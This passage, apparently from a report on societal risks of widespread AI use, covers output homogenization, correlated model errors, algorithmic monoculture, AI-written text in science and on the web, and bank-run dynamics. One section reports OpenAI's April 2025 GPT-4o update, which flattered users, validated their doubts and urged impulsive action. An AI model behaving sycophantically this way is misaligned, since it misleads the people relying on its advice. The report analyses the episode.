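Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, retested these results and found that random pairs were too weak a baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and a tone, so they look alike even if their ideas differ. The researchers paired answers from the original study that responded to the same request with different ideas. Between 20 and 32 per cent of those pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity, compared with 61 per cent of all same-request pairs in a test by Jiang and colleagues. Models do repeat themselves,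 but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

In the retest, 15 newer models wrote 750 metaphors about time, 80.5 per cent of which compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so the models may be narrowing human expression or simply reproducing it. Human answers to the same request would help to settle this. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few in a pilot but did not use them as a baseline, because they suspected that language models had written most of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) does cite a comparison with people, by Wenger and Kenett, in which models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's answers did.

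Models that make similar mistakes can do a lot of harm. Kim and colleagues examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them, which suggests that mistakes become more alike as models improve.

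Models can also easily agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. Whatever the cause, when a user checks one chatbot against another, the second will often repeat the first one's mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

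### What people change before they accept

Users can still add variety by rewriting what a model gives them. In an early experiment on this, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story and offered some of them story ideas from GPT-4. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had received help. Writers who could request up to five ideas scored 8.1 per cent higher on novelty and 9.0 per cent higher on usefulness than writers without AI, and the least creative writers gained most.

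Stories by writers with access to AI also resembled each other more, by about a tenth of the range of similarity among the unaided stories. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better with AI but readers as a group get a narrower choice.

An experiment with a few hundred writers cannot show what happens as AI spreads through a whole population. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, supply a formula for that. They define diversity as the average difference between two pieces of work picked at random. If a share *x* of people use the same AI system, both pieces come from unaided people with probability (1 − *x*)², both from AI users with probability *x*², and one from each with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). The diversity of the whole is therefore

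*D*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)²*D*₀ + *x*²*D*₁ + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*D*₀₁

where *D*₀ is the diversity among unaided people, *D*₁ the diversity among AI users, and *D*₀₁ the average difference between the two groups' work.

With invented values of 1, 0.6 and 0.9, diversity is 0.98 at 10 per cent adoption, almost no apparent change. It falls to 0.85 at 50 per cent and 0.6 at full adoption, so the second half of the population to adopt reduces diversity more than the first. The curve always bends this way with the measure that Nguyen and colleagues use, which means an early study of a few adopters would underestimate the eventual loss.

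Researchers tested different ways of sharing work between people and AI in two tasks, writing short stories and proposing scientific hypotheses. They collected 50 answers for each combination of task and method, then simulated adoption by mixing answers produced with and without AI. Diversity fell fastest when people copied the AI's answer. When the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the final text, diversity at full adoption was slightly below the unaided level for stories and above it for hypotheses. Drawing on five models and a range of personas also preserved more variety in most cases, and one company could do this without any competitors.

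The reward people expect for their work also affects how much they change AI drafts. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran two randomised trials in which people wrote short stories (200 participants) or a sales pitch for a camera (400 participants), half of them with an AI assistant. Most of those with AI asked for at least one complete draft. These drafts were very similar, and many of the stories began with "I woke up". Editing made the texts much more varied, though on most measures they were still less varied than texts by people working alone.

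Some participants could earn a bonus for originality and others for technical quality. The originality bonus made AI users' pitches clearly more varied, but its effect on the smaller set of stories was not statistically significant. Participants with more experience of AI relied more on its suggestions and produced more similar work, which suggests that practice alone will not prevent this similarity.

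One argument for limiting each person's pace is that people with time to edit add something of their own. In the story trial, writers with AI recovered much of the variety, but they took nearly as long on average as those without it (18.6 minutes versus 20.6). A cap would restore variety in this way only if people spent the extra time editing.

### One update for everybody

In April 2025 OpenAI accidentally influenced a very large number of people in the same way. On 24 April it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but not how many of them had talked to the updated model.

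OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the launch, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

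This episode is a problem for the argument that human approval keeps AI safe. People judged the answers one at a time and at their own speed, and their approval helped cause the fault. A user could tell whether an answer was pleasing but couldn't see that the model was pleasing everyone else in the same way.

OpenAI could also correct the error for everyone at once. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began to withdraw the update on Monday. The withdrawal took about 24 hours, and users did not have to do anything. If millions of people had each picked up a bad habit from a different adviser, nobody could have corrected them all in a day. Reliance on one model therefore also makes some errors much easier to fix.

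That advantage depends on somebody noticing the error. GPT-4o's flattery was obvious within days, but a shift of one percentage point in people's decisions would not be. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift from 50 to 51 per cent, a researcher would need to compare about 39,000 decisions made with the old model and 39,000 made with the new one. No user could do this, but a company with a billion users easily could if it measured what people decided and not only whether they liked the answers. A rollback also repairs only the model, and would not undo a decision someone had already made on its advice, such as resigning from a job that weekend.

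### Algorithmic monoculture

When many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. The term comes from farming, where a monoculture is a single crop that one disease can destroy. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that an algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without such a disaster. In their model, employers who all adopt the same algorithm can make worse choices as a group, even though the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgement.

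In a simplified example, an algorithm wrongly rejects 20 per cent of good applicants and a human recruiter wrongly rejects 25 per cent, so each firm does better with the algorithm. But two recruiters judging independently would both reject the same good applicant only 6.25 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.25), while two firms using the same algorithm would both reject that applicant 20 per cent of the time.

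Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real CVs and job descriptions, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3 per cent would have got no interview (0.75 to the power of 20). When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Five or six firms ranking independently at random would have left out roughly the same share, so even with a variety of models, applicants had far fewer independent chances than the number of firms suggested.

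Random ranking exaggerates the problem, since competent recruiters would also agree that some applicants don't fit the job. Peng and Garg, two of the researchers on the simulation, argued in earlier work that monoculture can even help applicants on average, because firms hire about as many people either way and those who get offers have more of them to choose from. Monoculture hurts the people whom every firm turns down for the same reason.

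Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, explain that people with different tastes accept similar AI outputs because telling the system exactly what they want takes effort. In their model, people with common tastes accept the default output, people with more unusual tastes tell the system what they want, and those with the most unusual tastes do the work without AI. The resulting work varies less than people's preferences do.

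As a simplified example, suppose that people's preferences for formality in letters have a variance of 1, and that a short prompt conveys each preference with random error that also has a variance of 1. The AI system's best estimate is then halfway between the prompt and the average preference, so the formality of the letters has a variance of only 0.5. If a developer trains the next system on those letters, its estimate of the variance in people's preferences will be 0.5, and it will give the prompt a weight of only a third. The variance in the letters falls to 0.22, and after another round to 0.07, though nobody's preferences have changed. Castro and colleagues call this a "homogenization death spiral".

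The example assumes that users never change how they write their prompts. In the full model, some users respond to blander output by explaining more or no longer using AI, which slows the spiral and can reverse it for a while. In the example, if the system starts with the wrong idea of the average taste, half of that error remains in the first round of letters. A directional bias also affects what people produce in the full model, even though they try to remove it.

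As a remedy, Castro and colleagues propose making it easier for people to tell a model what they want. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI pointed to custom instructions, which let users describe how ChatGPT should behave, and promised a choice of default personalities. Memory of earlier conversations can supply context without any effort from the user, but OpenAI found that in some cases it had made the flattery worse. Two people can get differently worded advice, each fitted to their own life, and both be told they are right. Personal context makes the wording more varied, but it weakens a shared bias only if it changes what the model recommends.

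### Why more agents do not dilute a shared fault

An investor reduces risk by holding many different assets, and it seems that a society with many AI agents should benefit in the same way. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove that it does not if the agents share a model. Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve System, give each agent two sources of loss. One is its own and averages μ. The other is a shock to the shared model, such as a bad update, which has probability *p* and costs every agent *M* on average. They then look at the worst cases, meaning the worst share *q* of all possible outcomes. As the number of agents grows, the average loss per agent in those cases approaches

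*Mp*/*q* + μ

as long as *p* is no larger than *q*. The number of agents does not appear in the result.

Suppose the shock has a 1 per cent probability and causes a loss of 100 per agent, each agent's own losses average 1, and we look at the worst 5 per cent of cases (*q* = 5 per cent). One in five of those cases includes the shock, so the average loss across them is 21 per agent. Without the shock, that average would approach 1 as the number of agents grows, because the agents' own losses average out. The loss per agent in the worst cases is about the same for ten thousand agents as for a billion, but the total loss is a hundred thousand times as large for a billion.

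The proof follows almost directly from the assumption that a shock can hit every agent at once. It doesn't show how likely such a shock is, and Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers only for illustration. They also argue that monitoring cannot reduce the risk when the harm is irreversible, because a repair comes too late. OpenAI's rollback fits the opposite case, in which most of the harm would have come later. Less can be repaired once an agent has transferred money or deleted records.

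Competition between AI companies helps by making catastrophes smaller, though it doesn't make trouble rarer. If half of the agents in the example move to a second model whose faults are independent of the first's, each shock hits only half as many agents, but shocks are about twice as frequent. The average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases stays at 21 per agent, while in the worst 1 per cent it falls from 101 to about 51. The benefit is smaller if both models make the same mistakes, as the studies of errors suggest they often do.

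In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2026), Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh treat the failure of one widely used model and the simultaneous failure of several similar models as separate risks. They criticise the EU AI Act for tying systemic risk to the most advanced models, which it identifies mainly by the amount of computation used in training. A smaller model used in hundreds of services could escape the rules even though a single fault in it would affect all those services. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, instead bases its strictest duties on reach, applying them to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

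Even agents built on different models can fail together if they react to one another. In an extension of their model, Nagaraj and Lee add to each agent's loss a fraction λ of the others' average loss. This multiplies the whole group's losses by 1/(1 − λ), so they double when λ is a half. Nagaraj and Lee also show that if agents copy each other more as conditions get worse, as depositors do in a bank run, the group faces a shared risk even without a common model or a common shock.

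## Fast shifts in writing and knowledge sharing

AI has already caused society-wide change through uses that individual people each started and accepted. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, language models have come to supply part of the text in most biomedical papers and about a quarter of web pages. Usually somebody asked a model for wording, looked at the result and decided to use it, as the safety case recommends. The change did not require agents to copy one another, and hardly anybody had to work unusually fast.

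### How researchers estimate AI use in text

Readers often cannot tell whether a model wrote a given paragraph, but models favour certain words, and this preference is visible across thousands of texts. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, adapted a method from pandemic research that compares a year's deaths with the number predicted from earlier years. Using 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024, they extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict how often it would appear in 2024. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as predicted. In 2021, most of the words far above their trend concerned COVID-19, such as "remdesivir". In 2024, more than twice as many words were far above their trend, and nearly all were style words, such as "crucial" and "notably".

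Two of the same researchers worked through an example with a newer version of the method. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, found the word "these" in 50 per cent of abstracts from December 2025, when the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33 per cent. Out of every 100 abstracts, then, 17 more than expected contained the word, so authors must have used AI on at least 17. But that minimum is too low, because some of the abstracts that AI edited would have contained "these" anyway. Let β be the share of abstracts that authors wrote or edited with AI. The overall frequency of the word is

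*q* = (1 − β)*p*ₕ + β*p*ₐ

where *p*ₕ is its frequency in abstracts without AI and *p*ₐ its frequency in abstracts with AI. Solving for the share gives

β = (*q* − *p*ₕ) / (*p*ₐ − *p*ₕ)

Nobody can observe *p*ₐ directly, but it cannot exceed 1, so the share is at least 0.17/0.67, or about 25 per cent. As a check, if authors used AI on 25 of the 100 abstracts, and "these" appears in all 25 and in a third of the other 75, the total is 50.

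A single marker word gives only a minimum for the share of AI-edited texts, so Holzwarth and colleagues count texts that contain at least one word from a large set. With enough marker words, nearly every AI-edited text contains one, so *p*ₐ is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true share. When they tested the method on simulated texts with a known share of AI use, its estimates were within two percentage points of that share.

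Mixture models use the same equation but estimate *p*ₐ. Researchers take texts from before ChatGPT, have a model rewrite them, and measure how often each word appears in the two versions. Suppose a word appears in 1 per cent of human sentences and 11 per cent of AI sentences. If it appears in 3 per cent of sentences in a new collection, AI accounts for (3 − 1)/(11 − 1), or 20 per cent, of them. Real models fit many words at once. The method's weakness is that its estimate depends on the model and prompt used to make the AI sample. If the word had appeared in only 6 per cent of the AI sentences, the estimate for the same collection would be (3 − 1)/(6 − 1), or 40 per cent. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two research groups that estimated AI use in the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 and got 18 and 35 per cent.

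### Biomedical papers

Kobak and colleagues concluded that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5 per cent of the abstracts published in 2024, or about 200,000 papers a year. Their estimate was 13.6 per cent using a set of 291 rarer marker words and 13.4 per cent using a separate set of ten common ones. The lower bound was about 5 per cent for papers from the United Kingdom and 41 per cent for computational papers from China.

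The newer estimates come from the full text of almost 1.2 million open-access papers.

| Share with signs of AI use | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Whole papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |
| A random 255-word passage from a paper | 7% | 21% | 36% | 40% |

The figure for 2024 abstracts is more than twice the earlier minimum. Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the difference to the older method, which did not count AI-edited abstracts that would have contained a marker word even without AI. The samples also differ, since the newer one covers only open-access papers. Kobak and colleagues had already found heavy AI use at two large open-access publishers, MDPI and Frontiers.

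The 89 per cent includes papers in which a model may have polished a single paragraph, which is why the share for a random passage is less than half as high. All of these estimates also assume that people's own vocabulary would have followed its old trend. If scientists now write "crucial" more often because they read so much AI text, the method counts their own prose as AI's. If they delete words known as signs of AI, it misses some AI use. As a rough check, over 70 per cent of researchers in a survey by the publisher Wiley said in mid-2025 that they used AI to help them write, close to the 77 per cent estimated for papers that year.

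The shift took three years, and a limit on each researcher would barely have affected it. Someone who writes six papers a year would stay within a cap of one AI-assisted paper a month. The cap of 50 messages a day considered earlier would let them edit a whole paper over a few days.

### Complaints, press releases, job adverts and UN texts

The change came faster outside science. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, fitted a mixture model to four kinds of text from January 2022 onwards: 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 537,413 company press releases, 304.3 million LinkedIn job adverts and 15,919 press releases from United Nations country teams. The table gives the estimated share of text that a language model wrote or substantially changed.

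| Text | Starting level | During 2023 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints | 1.5% (false alarms) | 15.3% in August | 17.7% in August 2024 |
| Company releases on Newswire | 2–3% (false alarms) | 24.3% in December | 23.8% in September 2024 |
| UN releases | 3.1% in early 2023 | 10.1% in the third quarter | 13.7% in the third quarter of 2024 |
| Job adverts from small firms | 0–2% (false alarms) | 6–10% in July | Level or slightly lower in October 2023 |

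Most of the rise happened within a year of ChatGPT's release. AI writing also spread among people who often get new technology late. Complaints from areas with fewer graduates contained slightly more AI text (19.9 per cent) than those from better-educated areas (17.4 per cent). Among employers, small firms founded after 2015 used AI most, and it produced up to 15 per cent of the text in their adverts for some types of job. Across all LinkedIn adverts, including those from large companies, the share was only 3 to 4 per cent.

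A per-person cap would probably not have mattered here. Most people seldom complain to a financial regulator. The small firms in the table posted at most two vacancies a year, so only a cap below two a year would have affected them. UN country teams worldwide together issued about 480 releases a month. A strict cap might have limited a public relations agency that writes for many clients, but the agency could have shared the work among its staff.

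Liang and colleagues found that growth levelled off from late 2023. They suggest that everyone who wanted help with writing may already have had it, or that newer models may have written in ways their method could no longer detect. Later evidence from other kinds of text counts against a general ceiling. AI use in biomedical papers kept rising through 2025. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), a study of Japan's main public research grants, estimated that AI wrote 19.2 per cent of the 12,101 project abstracts for the 2026 financial year. The share was close to zero in 2022 and became clearly visible only in 2025. Each project has one abstract, so this change too happened without anyone needing to act often.

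### A quarter of the web

The broadest estimate comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 5.1 million pages from January 2019 to August 2026 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. By August 2026, about 24 per cent of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

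Visokay and colleagues used detectors, programs that classify each text as human or AI. A detector can wrongly flag human text or miss AI text, and the error rates vary with language, length and type of site. One of their two detectors caught only about 15 per cent of AI text in languages other than English, so they used it only for English. To estimate false alarms, they ran the detectors on pages from before 2022, when hardly anyone published AI text. To estimate misses, they used texts of known origin. If a detector flags 30 per cent of pages, catches 80 per cent of AI pages and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones, the true share of AI pages is (30 − 5)/(80 − 5), or a third. The corrected estimates are more reliable than a raw count, provided that newer models are no harder to detect than those in the test texts.

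About four-fifths of the growth in AI text came from sites that few others link to, such as a Louisville dog-walking service and a Swedish rabbit breeder. These sites hold about 70 per cent of all pages, so their share of the growth is only somewhat larger than their share of pages. In August 2026 AI text appeared on 27.5 per cent of pages in the least connected group and 11.6 per cent in the most connected, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union.

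The typical little-known site has between 9 and 28 pages, so an owner limited to one AI-written page a day could fill it within a month. A cap might still restrain people who run hundreds of sites with automated publishing software. The estimates count pages, not publishers, so they cannot show how much of the rise such operators caused.

By contrast, the marketing firm Graphite found that the share of newly published English articles containing AI text held roughly steady from early 2025 to early 2026, a result Visokay and colleagues discuss. If the share among new articles is steady, the share among all pages would rise more and more slowly as it approached that level. The acceleration probably comes from elsewhere, such as pages in other languages, shop and business pages, or old pages revised with AI.

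### Whether authors publish more

Help with writing may also increase the number of papers each scientist produces. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, papers that authors post before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. They treated the first abstract that their mixture model flagged as the start of an author's AI use, and compared the author's output with that of similar authors who had not been flagged. After adoption, output was 36 per cent higher on arXiv, 53 per cent higher on the biology archive bioRxiv and 60 per cent higher on SSRN, an archive for the social sciences. The gains ranged from 23.7 per cent for arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3 per cent for bioRxiv authors with Asian names at Asian institutions.

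Much of that rise may come from the way the researchers dated adoption. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, point out that the month before an author's first flagged paper has no flagged papers by definition. Authors tend to write little in such months. If a detector flagged 30 per cent of papers at random, and output varied at random from month to month, an author's average output in a month without a flag would be 70 per cent of normal. A return to normal would look like a 43 per cent increase.

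Renault and colleagues tested this on arXiv's records. With a detector like the original one, they found a rise of about 43 per cent after "adoption". Flagging papers at random gave a rise of about 35 per cent, and flagging any abstract that contained "data", "paper" or "find" gave about 45 per cent. Running the detector on papers from before ChatGPT existed still gave a rise of about 12 per cent.

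In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that the problem is real but argue that it does not fully explain their results. They took authors whose papers they had flagged in 2023 and compared their output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022, so that the period used to date adoption was separate from the periods used to measure output. Output rose by 17 or 25 per cent, depending on how strict the detector was, and the same test on older data found no increase. This comparison has no control group, so other changes between the two years could have contributed. A stricter test that included later adopters among the controls found an increase of about 7 per cent. They do not claim that AI caused the increase, since scientists who are about to publish more may also be more likely to take up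 new tools. These gains are well below their original averages, but they would still be large for tools that had been available for only 18 months and were much weaker than today's.

Almost no cap on papers per author would have prevented this increase. An author who wrote three papers a year and increased their output by the full 36 per cent would write about four, and arXiv's current limit is 24 a year.

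### AI-written peer reviews

Peer review is a form of human approval, so it matters whether people still do the judging. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference, publishes its reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran a detector on the reviews for the 2026 conference. It classified 15,899 of them, or 21 per cent, as entirely AI-written, and more than half as containing some AI text. Emi works for Pangram, which sells the detector. When he tested it on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, it classified none as fully AI-written.

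That test does not show how well the detector separates reviews that a model wrote from reviews that a person wrote and a model polished. *Sem-Detect* (2026) reports results from Pangram's detector and a rival on about 600 reviews from the same conference. Pangram's classified 24 per cent as AI-written, 32 per cent as AI-refined and 44 per cent as human, while the rival gave 5, 61 and 34 per cent. Both found AI involvement in more than half of the reviews (56 and 66 per cent), and their results differ mainly in how many of those reviews they classified as written by AI rather than refined by it.

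Authors' complaints are some evidence that Pangram's AI detector is accurate. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) identifies 58 cases in which authors accused a particular reviewer of using AI to write a review, and Pangram had classified 50 of those reviews as fully AI-written. But authors complain about blatant cases, such as reviews that cite nonexistent papers, so the agreement is little evidence of Pangram's accuracy on ambiguous ones.

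Emi also found that reviews with more AI text gave higher scores, and he concluded that reviewers had delegated their judgement to AI as well as the writing. He argues that the scores would have stayed the same if reviewers had used AI only to tidy their prose. This inference is plausible but uncertain, because generous or hurried reviewers may be more likely to use AI.

The change took at most three annual rounds of reviewing, since reviewers wrote these reviews in autumn 2025. A cap on each reviewer would not have stopped it, because ICLR reports that 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each. To check quality, the organisers ran two detectors and alerted the senior reviewers in charge of a paper only when both classified a review as entirely AI-written, because they considered detection "far from perfect".

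### Questions that programmers stopped asking

AI has also led people to share less knowledge in public. Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask and answer questions, and anyone can read and correct the result. In a 2023 preprint, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs estimated that weekly posts fell by 16 per cent after ChatGPT appeared. The version published in 2024, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimated a fall of about 25 per cent within six months. Both estimates compare Stack Overflow with similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less, such as Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had limited access to it.

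By 2026 Stack Overflow had almost no new questions. Its public database showed 207,000 new questions for March 2014. For July 2026, PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* gives 1,442, and *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication Huxiu, gives 1,304. The counts may differ because moderators delete some questions. By either count, the number has fallen by more than 99 per cent.

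ChatGPT cannot have caused all of that. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. Huxiu blames strict moderation, under which nearly half of new users had their questions closed or downvoted. If Stack Overflow was already shrinking faster than the comparison sites, part of the 25 per cent comes from this older decline. But a slow loss of newcomers does not easily explain a sharp drop within six months.

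Burtch and colleagues found in *Beyond Code* (2025) that ChatGPT reduced questions on Stack Overflow but had no effect on Reddit, a general discussion site. People may go to Reddit for company and opinions as well as answers, which would make a chatbot a poorer substitute.

Experienced members are leaving too. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).

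Programmers have nearly stopped adding new problems and solutions to Stack Overflow, though its archive of more than 24 million questions remains available. They now work out new problems in private conversations that nobody else can read or correct. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warned that this would also deprive future models of training data. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reports that a senior vice-president at the company rejected predictions that the site is dying, writing that they confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the loss of that knowledge.

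Even in its best month, the site received only about 6,700 questions a day worldwide, fewer than three for every million messages people sent ChatGPT each day in mid-2025. A programmer who used to post one question a week could instead send a chatbot a handful of messages. A cap would have kept those questions on the public site only if it stopped people from asking a chatbot even one technical question a week.

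Wikipedia's losses are much smaller. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported that human page views had fallen about 8 per cent over the preceding months compared with the same months of 2024. It calculated this after improving its method for excluding bots that imitate human readers. The foundation attributed the decline to the effect of generative AI and social media on how people look for information, especially search engines that answer questions directly, and warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors. Huxiu also describes a lasting fall in genuine visits. People who read AI summaries above search results did not request them, so a cap on requests or approvals could not have slowed this shift.

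### Changed wording and changed thought

A new vocabulary doesn't prove that people think differently. Before 2023, papers from countries where most people do not speak English as a first language contained far fewer of the marker words than papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025 the two groups used them almost equally often, and Holzwarth and colleagues estimated AI use at 72 per cent in the first group and 37 per cent in the second. A Korean team, for example, may have used a model only to put its findings into fluent English.

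Other evidence suggests that AI also affects the content of papers. Authors were about twice as likely to use AI on a passage in the discussion section, where they interpret their results, as on one in the methods section (68 against 32 per cent in December 2025). Kusumegi and colleagues also found a change in what scientists read. After Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26 per cent more often than expected from the trend among Google users, and they opened more recent work. AI seems to have widened people's reading in this case, whereas the experiments on story writing found a narrower range of ideas.

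The same researchers found that polished prose is no longer a sign of quality. Among preprints written without AI, those with more complex language were more likely to appear later in a journal or conference. Among AI-assisted preprints, the relationship reversed. Some authors also clearly did not check the text they accepted. Naito cites a finding that about one in twenty papers accepted at two large computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented. Both the authors and the reviewers had approved those papers.

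People may also have begun to talk like chatbots. Yakura and colleagues (2024, cited by Holzwarth and colleagues) analysed about 280,000 videos of talks on academic institutions' YouTube channels and found that speakers used words typical of ChatGPT more often after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that a model had helped to write. Kobak and colleagues expect this influence on people's own language to be much smaller and slower than direct editing by AI, but it appeared within two years. Limits on AI use cannot stop this kind of spread, because a speaker can pick up such a word from a colleague's lecture without ever using a chatbot.

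## Bank runs and trading surges made of ordinary individual decisions

AI writing took months or years to spread, but in finance, people who each make one or two decisions at an ordinary speed can cause large changes within days or even hours. Two well-documented cases are the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank and the 2021 surge in GameStop's share price. People made these decisions without AI assistants, so the cases give a baseline for how fast a crowd can already move.

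### How sensible withdrawals can break a bank

A bank lets customers withdraw their deposits on any day but lends the money out for years. In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained why this exposes even a healthy bank to a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw because they expect others to do so. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) illustrates their model with 100 depositors who each put in $1. The bank invests the $100 in assets that pay $2 per dollar later, but only $1 if the bank has to sell them early. It promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and about $1.81 to anyone who waits. Every depositor knows that 25 of the 100 will need their money early.

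If only those 25 withdraw, the bank pays out $32, and the remaining $68 doubles to $136, enough to pay the other 75 about $1.81 each. If *n* people withdraw early, each person who waits gets

2 × (100 − 1.28*n*) / (100 − *n*)

| Early withdrawals | Money left to grow | Payment to each person who waits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $68.00 | $1.81 |
| 50 | $36.00 | $1.44 |
| 57 | $27.04 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $10.40 | $0.69 |
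| 79 | Nothing | Nothing |

A depositor who expects 50 of the 100 depositors to withdraw early should wait, because waiting pays $1.44 and withdrawing early pays $1.28. One who expects 57 early withdrawals should withdraw at once, because the tipping point is 56.25 per cent of depositors. If everyone expects fewer early withdrawals than that, only the 25 who need their money withdraw, but if everyone expects more, all 100 do.

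In the model, every depositor makes one withdrawal whether or not there is a run. The run happens because 75 people bring their withdrawals forward to the same day. Even a limit of one withdrawal per person would not prevent it, and nobody has to think or act quickly for it to happen.

Diamond points out that a run on a bank people trust needs a signal that nearly all depositors see and believe the others see. A newspaper story about a bank's troubles could start a run even if many readers knew it was wrong, because they might expect other people to act on it.

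Banks and governments have two main remedies, neither of which limits how fast an individual depositor can act. A bank can announce that it will pay only the first 25 people who ask, which assures everyone else that their $1.81 is safe and leaves them no reason to rush. But if 30 people really need cash that day, the bank turns five of them away. A government can insure deposits, backed by its power to tax, so that nobody gains by rushing to withdraw.

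### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of its April 2023 review of the failure, describes a bank with about $209 billion in assets whose customers were mostly technology start-ups and their investors. Its parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-dated bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, so most of the money belonged to customers with a reason to withdraw it early.

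On Wednesday 8 March 2023 the company announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion by selling new shares. Depositors took this as a sign of distress, and on Thursday they withdrew more than $40 billion. Fortune (2023) puts the figure at $42 billion, citing an order by California's bank regulator, and adds that the bank ended the day with a cash balance of minus $958 million. Between that evening and the next morning, the bank told its supervisors that it expected depositors to withdraw over $100 billion more on Friday. Regulators closed it on Friday morning.

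The economist Jonathan Rose compared this run with earlier ones in the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023).

| Bank | Start of run | Share withdrawn | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | May 1984 | 30% | 10 days |
| Washington Mutual | September 2008 | 10.1% | 16 days |
| Wachovia | September 2008 | 4.4% | 19 days |
| Silicon Valley Bank | 9 March 2023 | 25%, with another 62% expected | 1 day, with more due the next |
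| Signature Bank | 10 March 2023 | 20%, with another 9% expected | 1 day, with more due the next |
| First Republic | 10 March 2023 | 57% | 7 to 14 days |

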